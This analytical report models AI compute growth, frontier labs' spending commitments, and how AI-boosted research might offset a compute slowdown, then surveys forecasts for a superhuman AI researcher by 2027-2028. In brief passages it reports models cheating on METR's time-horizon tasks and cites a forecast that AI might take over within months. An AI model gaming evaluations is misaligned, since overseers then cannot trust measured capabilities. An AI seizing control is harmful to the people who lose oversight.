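Better chips will add to this growth. If the chips added in 2027 are 1.4 to 2 times as efficient as the average installed chip, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.7x to 3.4x that year and Anthropic's about 2.3x to 2.8x. Anthropic's figure is probably too low, because the company has other suppliers. AMD, for example, is due to start supplying it with 2 GW of chips in the first half of 2027, according to Forkast. But both companies would have to beat these projections to match OpenAI's fourfold growth in 2024 and 2025.

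Anthropic's spending commitments also point to fast growth in 2027 and slower growth afterwards. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending has been growing about 4x a year, compared with 3x at OpenAI. It spent roughly $22 billion over the 12 months to the end of September. It owes $70.7 billion over the next 12 months under existing commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*. That is 3.2 times as much, though not all of it is for compute.

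The same filing projects $451.6 billion of costs by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. Tripling again would take about $210 billion in the year from October 2027, so Anthropic would have to sign contracts for much more capacity. It still has time, particularly if it rents capacity that others have already built.

Some of Anthropic's planned spending on compute could be cancelled. Either company can end Anthropic's first SpaceX contract, worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Later deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Other agreements require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, while its customers can leave at any time, according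 to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

Google DeepMind's compute is harder to project because Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers, and its advertising and search systems. About half of Google's machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025. Google expected that share to be slightly more than half in 2026 and has given no figure for 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 1.58 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 420,000 a year earlier, but the 2025 figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. If DeepMind keeps its share and Google's total compute grows as fast as the world's, DeepMind's compute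 would grow 2x to 3x in 2027. It could grow less if Google rents a larger share of its chips to Anthropic and other customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic's plans look achievable in 2027, when they would together add about 11 or 12 GW. That is about a third of the world's new AI chips if 35 GW are installed that year. Doubling their power again in 2028 would take another 22 or 23 GW, which is more than half of world installations if new chip factories allow those to grow 1.2x, to about 42 GW. After that, the two companies can't grow faster than the supply for much longer. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, sustaining fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

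### Whether longer lead times slow growth

In October 2025 Epoch AI predicted that compute growth would slow well before developers ran out of chips to rent. It argued that investors don't know what a much larger model will earn, so they prefer to fund a moderate expansion and see how the resulting products sell before deciding on the next one. Each expansion takes longer to plan and build than the last, so investors wait longer between decisions.

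| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

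Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year, a pace that would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected the cluster around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5x a year over ten years. Epoch AI noted that the effect could be smaller if companies seek permits before they have funding, or if better tests let them tell sooner what a model will be worth.

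Growth in 2026 was faster than even the 2.2x in the version without delays. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, so 2.2x growth would have meant about $36 billion in 2026, but it planned to spend about $50 billion. Higher prices account for part of the difference, but the forecasts of 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year imply that OpenAI's power capacity also grew faster than 2.2x.

One reason is that a developer can rent capacity that another company has already built. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It began using the capacity that month and paid the full price by the summer. The table gives a lead time of two to three years for a deal of this size, up to $15 billion a year, but Anthropic avoided most of that wait because SpaceX had already built the capacity. Developers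 can do this only while other companies have chips to spare, so the argument should apply better once OpenAI and Anthropic take most new chips.

Investors were also less cautious than Epoch AI had assumed. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), while spending only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Suppliers used their own credit to help. In one arrangement, a separate company borrows money to buy chips for Anthropic, and Broadcom backs the debt.

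Schedules at the largest building sites have moved in both directions. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it later estimated that the site would have 1.63 GW in 2028. Microsoft's Wisconsin site and OpenAI's New Mexico campus have been delayed.

The argument has therefore failed as a forecast for 2026, but a single year is weak evidence about the trillion-dollar scale. Tripling from $16 billion to $50 billion is about half of a tenfold increase on a log scale, which should add only about six months to lead times. Longer lead times are more likely to matter in 2028, when easily rented chips will be scarcer and growth will depend on new power plants and chip factories.

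### The size of the largest training runs

Even if a company's total compute grows more slowly, its largest training run can keep growing at the old rate for a while. The compute in a run is

$$C = N \times P \times u \times T$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $P$ is each chip's peak speed, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and $T$ is how long it lasts. Suppose a company's total compute triples in a year. If it also raises the share of its compute devoted to the run from 20% to 26% and lengthens the run from 90 to 100 days, the run's compute grows 3 × 1.3 × 1.11 = 4.3x.

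Longer training runs soon become unattractive. A company has to settle most of a model's design before training starts, so a year-long run produces a model based on year-old methods. The chips also can't be used for experiments during the run.

The next limit is how many chips a company can use together to train one model. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest when they are at the same site and of the same type. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the Colossus 2 data centre will probably remain close to the largest until the second half of 2027, so a company already using one of the largest sites would have to link several to make its training runs much larger before then.

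Reinforcement learning loosens this limit because much of its compute goes to generating attempts at tasks, which different sites can do separately before sending back the results. It has also let companies scale up training quickly, because it started from a small base. If reinforcement learning takes 10% of a model's training compute, and the next model uses ten times as much compute for it while the rest stays the same, total training compute rises only 1.9x. Reinforcement learning would then take more than half of the total, and another tenfold increase would require almost six times as much compute overall.

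Epoch AI still estimates that the compute used in the largest frontier training runs is growing 4x to 5x a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. In October 2025, it thought 5x annual growth could continue for another one to two years if companies gave training a larger share of their compute.

Companies can grow their largest training runs faster than their total compute for a while. If a company gives half of its compute to R&D and 12% of that to final training runs, those runs use about 6% of its compute for the year. If the runs grow 4.5x a year while the company's total compute grows 2.5x to 3x, they would use 14% to 19% after two years. But a company that did all of this training in three months would need roughly 55% to 80% of its chips for those months, so it would have to turn away customers or stop most of its experiments. Growth in the largest runs will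 therefore probably fall towards 3x a year by the end of 2028, unless companies spread training over more of the year or take compute from the experiments that produce better methods.

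## When faster research outweighs slower compute growth

If growth in training compute falls towards 3x a year by the end of 2028, AI progress will slow unless algorithmic efficiency improves faster than before. A short calculation shows how much AI would have to raise researchers' productivity to prevent this.

The calculation starts from recent growth rates. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The growth of algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3x from the falling cost of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x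 a year.

### The break-even uplift

Suppose growth in training compute falls from 5x to 3x a year. To keep effective compute growing 15x, efficiency has to improve 5x a year instead of 3x. Because growth compounds, the right comparison is between logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 3} = 1.46$$

Algorithmic progress therefore has to be 1.46 times as fast as before. If compute growth falls to 2x a year, efficiency has to improve 7.5x a year, which means algorithmic progress has to be 1.83 times as fast as before.

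Greenblatt's formula, $S = L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$, gives the researcher uplift ($L$) needed to reach each of these speeds ($S$), where $E$ is experiment compute relative to its old trend. If experiment compute stays on that trend, $E$ is 1, and a speed of 1.46x requires an uplift of $1.46^{1/0.55}$, or 2.0x. If experiment compute is half of what the trend would have provided, the same speed requires an uplift of 3.5x.

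The table repeats the calculation with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes it much harder for labour to replace experiment compute. With the same weights, the formula becomes $S = 1/(0.55/L + 0.45/E)$.

| Growth in training compute | Experiment compute | Speed of algorithmic progress needed | Break-even uplift, elasticity 1 | Break-even uplift, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
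| 5x a year | half of trend | 1.00x | 1.8x | 5.5x |
| 3x a year | on trend | 1.46x | 2.0x | 2.4x |
| 3x a year | half of trend | 1.46x | 3.5x | no uplift is enough |
| 2x a year | on trend | 1.83x | 3.0x | 5.8x |
| 2x a year | half of trend | 1.83x | 5.3x | no uplift is enough |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute is 0.5, and experiment compute is half its usual level, even unlimited labour can't make algorithmic progress more than 1.11 times as fast. That is too little to make up for slower growth in training compute.

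Experiments use most of a company's research compute, so a company can sustain growth in its final training runs more easily than in its experiments. If experiment compute also grows 3x a year instead of 5x, it falls to half its old trend after 16 months. At 2x a year, this takes nine months. The on-trend rows therefore apply at the start of a slowdown, and the half-trend rows apply about a year into one.

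The 2.5x uplift that Kwa estimates for Anthropic in spring 2026 is enough to offset a fall in compute growth to 3x at first, but not once experiments have dropped to half of their trend. Cotra's estimate of about 10x exceeds every threshold in the elasticity-1 column.

### How far to trust the thresholds

The break-even uplift depends heavily on how fast efficiency was improving before. If better methods drove more of past progress, a shortage of compute hurts less and faster research helps more. If efficiency was improving 10x a year, as Ho guesses, offsetting a fall in compute growth to 3x a year takes an uplift of 1.4x with experiments on trend and 2.5x with experiments at half of trend. If it was improving 2x a year, the required uplifts are 2.7x and 4.8x.

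The calculation also assumes that efficiency would have kept improving 3x a year without any uplift, even with smaller training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt this. It estimates that a decade of better algorithms and data made training about 3,360 times as efficient at large scale. For models trained with only $10^{16}$ operations, the gain from algorithms could be as small as 20x. If half of the usual improvement came from larger training runs, slower compute growth would reduce that half, and researchers would have to speed up the other half to compensate. If compute growth fell to 3x a year, the break-even uplift would then be 4.4x instead of 2.0x, even if experiments stayed on trend.

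METR's finding that Anthropic's overall pace had roughly doubled is better evidence against an elasticity as low as 0.5. At the growth rates used here, doubling the pace without faster growth in training compute requires algorithmic progress to be about 3.5 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5 and experiment compute on trend, it can be at most 2.2 times as fast. So either labour replaces compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic had much more experiment compute than its old trend would have provided, or the true acceleration was near the low end of METR's range.

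In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. He still thinks bottlenecks could appear at higher uplifts, which he says was always the most plausible version of the argument. He also suggests that some of the acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If so, the doubling is weaker evidence about how well labour replaces compute.

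"Break-even" here means matching the old pace, from before AI did much of the research. Holding the doubled pace takes more uplift. In the elasticity-1 formula, doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 9.6x while compute growth stays at 5x. If growth in training compute fell to 3x, holding the doubled pace would take an uplift of about 12x with experiments on trend, or 21x with experiments at half of trend. Anthropic's progress could therefore slow down in 2027 or 2028 and still be faster than it was in 2024.

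### If compute growth holds or rises

When training and experiment compute both stay on trend, any uplift in researcher productivity makes progress faster. The next table gives the overall pace of progress as a multiple of the old pace.

| Training compute and experiment compute | 2.5x uplift | 5x uplift | 10x uplift | 10x uplift, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year, experiments at twice the trend | 1.51x | 1.94x | 2.56x | 2.04x |
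| 5x a year, experiments on trend | 1.27x | 1.58x | 2.03x | 1.40x |
| 3x a year, experiments on trend | 1.08x | 1.39x | 1.85x | 1.21x |
| 3x a year, experiments at half of trend | 0.90x | 1.13x | 1.46x | 0.83x |
| 2x a year, experiments at half of trend | 0.75x | 0.98x | 1.31x | 0.68x |

At an uplift of 2.5x, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on compute. At 10x, progress speeds up in every row if the elasticity is 1, and compute affects only how much it speeds up. If the elasticity is 0.5, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on compute even at 10x.

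Training compute may grow more slowly even if chip supplies keep growing at the same rate. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On the existing trend, developers would reach that limit around 2027, or possibly as late as 2029. If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year. If experiments stayed on trend, a 1.6x uplift in researcher productivity would offset this slowdown. Companies could also avoid it by using more chips for each run.

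Some forecasts of faster progress include compute growth that was already part of the old trend. In his July note for METR, Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5x, AI research would go 5.1 times as fast. The uplift contributes a factor of 2, and the extra compute contributes $8^{0.45}$, or about 2.5. But Kwa puts the current growth of compute at 3x a year, which is ninefold over two years, so the compute growth in his example is slightly below trend. Past progress also relied on fast-growing compute to find increasingly hard ideas, so only the factor of 2 is a reason to expect faster progress.

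### Why the uplift has to keep rising

An AI uplift that just offsets slower compute growth today won't be enough a year later. With returns to research of 1, raising efficiency growth from 3x to 5x a year takes an immediate 1.46x increase in research effort. Effort then has to grow 5x a year instead of 3x to sustain that pace, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Hiring and ordinary growth in experiment compute supplied the earlier 3x growth in effort, and AI has to supply the rest.

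The table shows the uplift that would keep the overall pace unchanged after growth in training compute falls to 3x a year. It uses Greenblatt's exponents and assumes hiring continues as before.

| Time since the slowdown began | Experiment compute stays on trend | Growth in experiment compute also falls from 5x to 3x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| One year | 5.1x | 7.7x |
| Two years | 13x | 30x |

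If experiments slow down too, the uplift has to grow about 3.8x a year for as long as the slowdown lasts. With returns to research of 1.89, the highest published central estimate, the uplift has to grow about 2.5x a year and would reach 12x after two years. A constant uplift can therefore offset a compute slowdown for months, but not for years.

According to Kwa's note, code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. His simplest formula converts these figures to uplifts of 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x. Uplift therefore grew at a rate of about 3.2x a year over the half-year, which is in the required range. But most of the rise came in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. In the second quarter, uplift grew at a rate of only 1.9x a year.

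Continued growth in uplift also depends on compute. Tadepalli distinguishes two ways better models add research labour. They can do more kinds of research tasks, or they can do more work per chip on the tasks AI already does. More work per chip isn't enough on its own, because the tasks left to people would still limit research. But if models take on new tasks without doing more work per chip, the same chips have to cover more work. In his model, the range of tasks grows quickly, with each doubling of the time horizon automating about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Work per chip was the tighter limit in 80% of his simulations, which hold the number of chips fixed. More chips would ease that limit. A compute slowdown would therefore leave companies with fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers to plan them.

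Public records of algorithmic progress give little sign so far that AI is speeding up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas is slowing it down. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) traced improvements on seven problems, including training a small language model quickly, compressing text and playing chess. AI contributed to recent records on two of them, but progress didn't clearly accelerate on any of the seven, as it did in mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because AI companies keep their best methods secret and spend far more on them than anyone spends on these problems.

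### The compute-slowdown model

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker wrote in November 2025, takes a more pessimistic view of slower compute growth. In its model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves only through experiment compute:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

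Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $C$ is training compute and $E$ is experiment compute. After a period of adjustment, $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If training and experiment compute grow together, everything on the right-hand side depends on compute, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving compute growth of 5x a year gives about 2.2x, not 2.5x. With no uplift, the break-even calculation keeps efficiency improving 3x a year, so this fall in compute growth slows progress by 30%. In the compute-slowdown model, the same fall slows progress by 50% because efficiency also improves more slowly.

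The model is exactly proportional only if a given percentage increase in training compute always raises the time horizon by a fixed percentage. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but were made with much the same methods. Ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship held fairly well over four orders of magnitude. But the gains seemed to taper off among the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

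The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own projections of its spending to 2030. Compute grows close to its old trend until about 2028, then more slowly. As a result, models first complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach a given task length later and more of the progress they need comes after compute growth has slowed. If the tapering among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

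As the paper notes, leaving out research labour rules out a self-sustaining acceleration by assumption. When an appendix adds human staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the appendix doesn't include uplift from AI that makes those staff more productive. In the elasticity-1 formula, a fast enough rise in uplift can offset the whole slowdown, but it would have to rise by a demanding 2.5x to 3.8x a year.

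### How the model compares with 2026

Because compute growth in the model doesn't slow until about 2028, the model's projection for 2026 is close to the old trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the old trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Mythos Preview had already reached about 17 hours in April, though the confidence interval is 8.5 to 55 hours.

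The same page gives METR's latest estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, which means the time horizon has been growing about 7x a year instead of 3.3x. In the paper's data, OpenAI's research and training compute had grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. If the two were strictly proportional, that compute would also have had to grow about 7x a year. But it grew only about 3.3x in 2025, assuming OpenAI divided its chips the same way as its spending.

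Something besides compute growth must therefore have lengthened time horizons. AI's help with research may have done so, but reinforcement learning is at least as likely an explanation for the earlier part of the period, when AI was contributing much less. These results count against the premise that compute alone sets the pace. They can't show what will happen when compute growth slows, because it hasn't yet slowed in the way the model assumes.

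Errors in the human task times probably don't explain the faster trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, handling uncertain times and failed human attempts in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. Cheating by models is a bigger problem for the newest results. METR's horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

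The faster trend also matters for the seven-year delay. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% reliability was about 3.1 hours, and reaching a month of work, or about 167 hours, would take 5.75 more doublings. If each doubling took seven months, the horizon would reach a month in about August 2029, and much of the growth would come after compute had slowed. If each took 129 days, it would reach a month in about April 2028, and the slowdown would hardly delay it. However, Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work suggests that real research may not follow the benchmark.

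## What forecasters expect for 2027 and 2028

Most forecasts for 2027 and 2028 give a date for a milestone, such as AI that can replace human researchers, rather than a pace of progress. An early date doesn't always require acceleration. If Anthropic kept up the pace that METR measured in 2026, it could reach milestones in 2027 or 2028 that some forecasters had recently expected around 2030.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

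The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, a company with SAR would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

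In August the same group had been much less sure, even about the "automated coder", a milestone that should come earlier. This is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its software engineers to do so. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070.

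The November forecast draws on several methods:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

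Extrapolating the trend in AI systems' research taste gives a date of 2027, even if automation doesn't speed up research any further. The forecast therefore depends more on progress continuing at its 2026 pace than on further acceleration. Such extrapolations also assume that compute keeps growing about as fast as it did during the period the trend is based on.

The AI Futures Project's full model, introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025), can represent slower growth in compute and staff. The *AI 2027* scenario had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this stretch would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for the slower growth they expected in training compute and staff, it moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, a delay of roughly six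 months to a year.

The February 2027 date in the table looks too early. In the median simulation behind it, AI's research taste already matched a typical researcher's in September 2026, but that month Anthropic still rated its newest model well below its own researchers. The dates moved later when the group also required the simulations to show AI speeding up progress by only 1.2x in May 2026.

### How the date depends on today's uplift

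The August update contains a simple model that shows why estimates of researcher uplift matter so much. It assumes that the amount by which coding uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. The time until an automated coder arrives is then

$$t = T \log_2\left(\frac{U^{*}-1}{U-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is today's coding uplift, $U^{*}$ is the uplift at which coding counts as fully automated, and $T$ is the doubling time. Kokotajlo used 2x, 20x and five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028.

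Kokotajlo's doubling time is a compromise. Anthropic's staff surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought it should be longer.

If the calculation starts in November 2026 and the other values stay the same, the date depends heavily on the starting uplift:

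| Coding uplift in November 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 2.5x | May 2028 |
| 4x | December 2027 |
| 10x | April 2027 |

Kwa estimated an overall researcher uplift of 2.5x at Anthropic in the spring, and Cotra estimated about 10x in November. Coding uplift is probably higher than overall uplift, so the two estimates don't translate directly into dates. But a disagreement that large about current uplift is enough to move the forecast by about a year.

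### Reliance on one assessment of one company

Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source. They conclude that AI alone was making progress 1.7x as fast, based on METR's figure of a doubled pace and its guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration (80% of a doubling on a log scale is $2^{0.8} = 1.74$).

Both inputs are uncertain. METR said that a total acceleration of 1.3x or 3x wouldn't surprise it, and Tadepalli credits AI's direct effect on researchers with only 44%. The same calculation then gives a wide range:

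| Total acceleration | If AI caused 44% | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.6x | 2.4x |

The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7x by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. For a reader who trusted the model and thought METR's finding was five times as likely if the speed-up was real, the finding would have raised that chance from 4% to only about 17%. Lifland and colleagues instead took the finding as a sign that the model was wrong. They may be right, but they describe their search for the error as highly preliminary and say they published quickly because the topic was urgent.

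This forecast requires SAR to arrive at only one company, so relying on evidence from a single company is less of a problem. Google DeepMind's finding of no significant speed-up doesn't contradict a prediction about Anthropic, but it does make it more likely that Anthropic's acceleration came partly from its own particular circumstances.

### Whether the speed-up compounds

Cotra doubts that the pace will stay at twice its old level, because better models speed up researchers further and each improvement then comes sooner than the last. She writes that a naive extrapolation of this trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

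The opposing force is that ideas get harder to find, and whether progress compounds depends on which effect is stronger.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters by the end of 2028. Call two years' worth of progress at the old pace one round. At twice the old pace, a round takes 12 months. Suppose that each completed round then multiplies the pace by a fixed factor:

| Change in pace after each round | Progress in the two years from October 2026 |
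|---|---|
| 0.8x | 3.6 years' worth |
| 1x | 4 years' worth |
| 1.2x | 4.5 years' worth |
| 1.5x | 5.5 years' worth |
| 2x | no limit |

With a factor of 2, each round takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3), so infinitely many would fit into two years. In practice something would prevent this, such as the time needed to train each new model. The AI Futures Project added training time to its model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. With a factor of 1.5, progress still accelerates, but two years bring only about 40% more of it than they would at a steady pace.

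Lifland and colleagues filtered their simulations using speed-ups of 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November, which would put the factor at 2 or more. The AI-driven pace would have risen 1.4x in six months, while Anthropic made at most about a year's worth of progress at the old pace. But two uncertain estimates six months apart are weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic's staff had also only recently received Mythos Preview, and the company was probably moving more compute into experiments. Neither change would raise the pace again unless Anthropic repeated it.

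### Other early dates

The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. On 25 November, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). Legg's minimal AGI is roughly an AI that can do the thinking tasks a typical person can, which is a lower bar than outperforming top experts at nearly everything.

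Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*), which means between the second half of 2028 and the second half of 2029. By AGI he means human-level ability across a broad range of thinking. Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, so his forecast may not depend on AI having already accelerated research.

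Paul Christiano, who helped develop ways to train AI from human feedback, said that very rapid progress was close and that AI might take over within six to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Doubts after METR's report

Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards earlier dates is right but that some people have taken it too far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If developers did nothing to slow down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He doesn't dispute METR's evidence, and he thinks people should have brought their forecasts forward months earlier. He is cautious because the data are noisy, and small errors in measuring an exponential trend become large errors in a forecast date. For example, if uplift starts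 at 4x in November 2026, the automated-coder formula gives a date of August 2027 with a doubling time of 3.5 months and mid-2028 with a doubling time of seven months.

People concluded from METR's report that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson is now much more confident in the first conclusion and moderately more confident in the second. For progress to accelerate this way, better models have to supply more research labour, the labour has to raise total research effort, and the effort has to produce better models. METR's report persuaded him that better models add labour faster than he had thought, but it gave him much less evidence about whether labour can keep raising research effort once compute is scarce.

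Davidson also sees a problem for sceptics who think AI had little to do with the recent acceleration. If research effort didn't rise much, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected. That would weaken the case that AI was already driving progress, but it would also make a later intelligence explosion more likely.

The best argument for slower progress in 2027 combines Davidson's doubt about compute with Tadepalli's argument that extra experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. A company can give experiments a larger share of its chips only until it can't take any more from training and customers. After that, experiment compute can grow only as fast as the company's total compute, and planned capacity suggests that total will grow more slowly in 2027 than in 2026. If training compute grew 3x a year and experiments fell to half of trend, Anthropic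 would progress at about 1.5 times the old pace even with a 10x uplift, down from about twice the old pace in 2026.

### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, is a detailed argument that compute will eventually hold AI back. The compute of the systems that train leading models was set to grow about 160x between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55x a year. Cheaper hardware supplies only about 1.4x a year of this. The rest comes from spending more:

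| Year | Cost of a frontier training system |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

Nesov thinks companies can barely afford the 2028 system and probably can't afford the 2030 one unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending levels off, compute will grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. Repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

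He sees two further obstacles. One is a shortage of text. Many models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which saves compute but requires more training data. He estimates that the best training run for such a model in 2028 would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, whereas the largest datasets developers had disclosed contained about 40 trillion. The other obstacle is that reinforcement learning may mostly draw out abilities a model already has. In one experiment he cites, models without this training did worse than the trained versions when given a few attempts at a problem, but overtook them somewhere between eight and 400 attempts.

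One commenter expected progress to lag behind compute because companies need time to learn how to use larger systems, so if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. They guessed that even if hiring and compute growth stopped completely, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Another commenter thought compute would keep growing by about 1.56x a year instead of 1.4x, because chip factories would continue to expand.

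Nesov's argument therefore gives little reason to doubt fast progress in 2027 and 2028. Events in 2026 have also weakened parts of it, though the shortage of text remains. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion by July (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), which makes a $140 billion system easier to finance. By October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which is hard to explain if reinforcement learning adds no new abilities.

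If compute growth did fall to 1.4x a year, AI would have to contribute much more to keep progress at its old pace. With the growth rates used for the break-even calculation, Greenblatt's formula requires an uplift of about 4x if experiment compute stays on trend and 7x if it falls to half the trend level. If experiment compute also grew only 1.4x a year, it would fall to half the trend level in less than seven months.

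### Slowing from 2027 because of costly reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects a slowdown sooner. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning (RL) is a surprisingly inefficient use of compute. Most of its benefit comes from teaching models to think for longer before they answer. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer thinking each time someone uses the model.

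In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord predicted a slight slowdown in 2026 and an "appreciable" one from 2027. He thought companies could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched the compute used for the main phase of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. A company that increased RL compute tenfold every year would reach this limit by early 2028. After that, its RL compute could grow only as fast as its total training compute.

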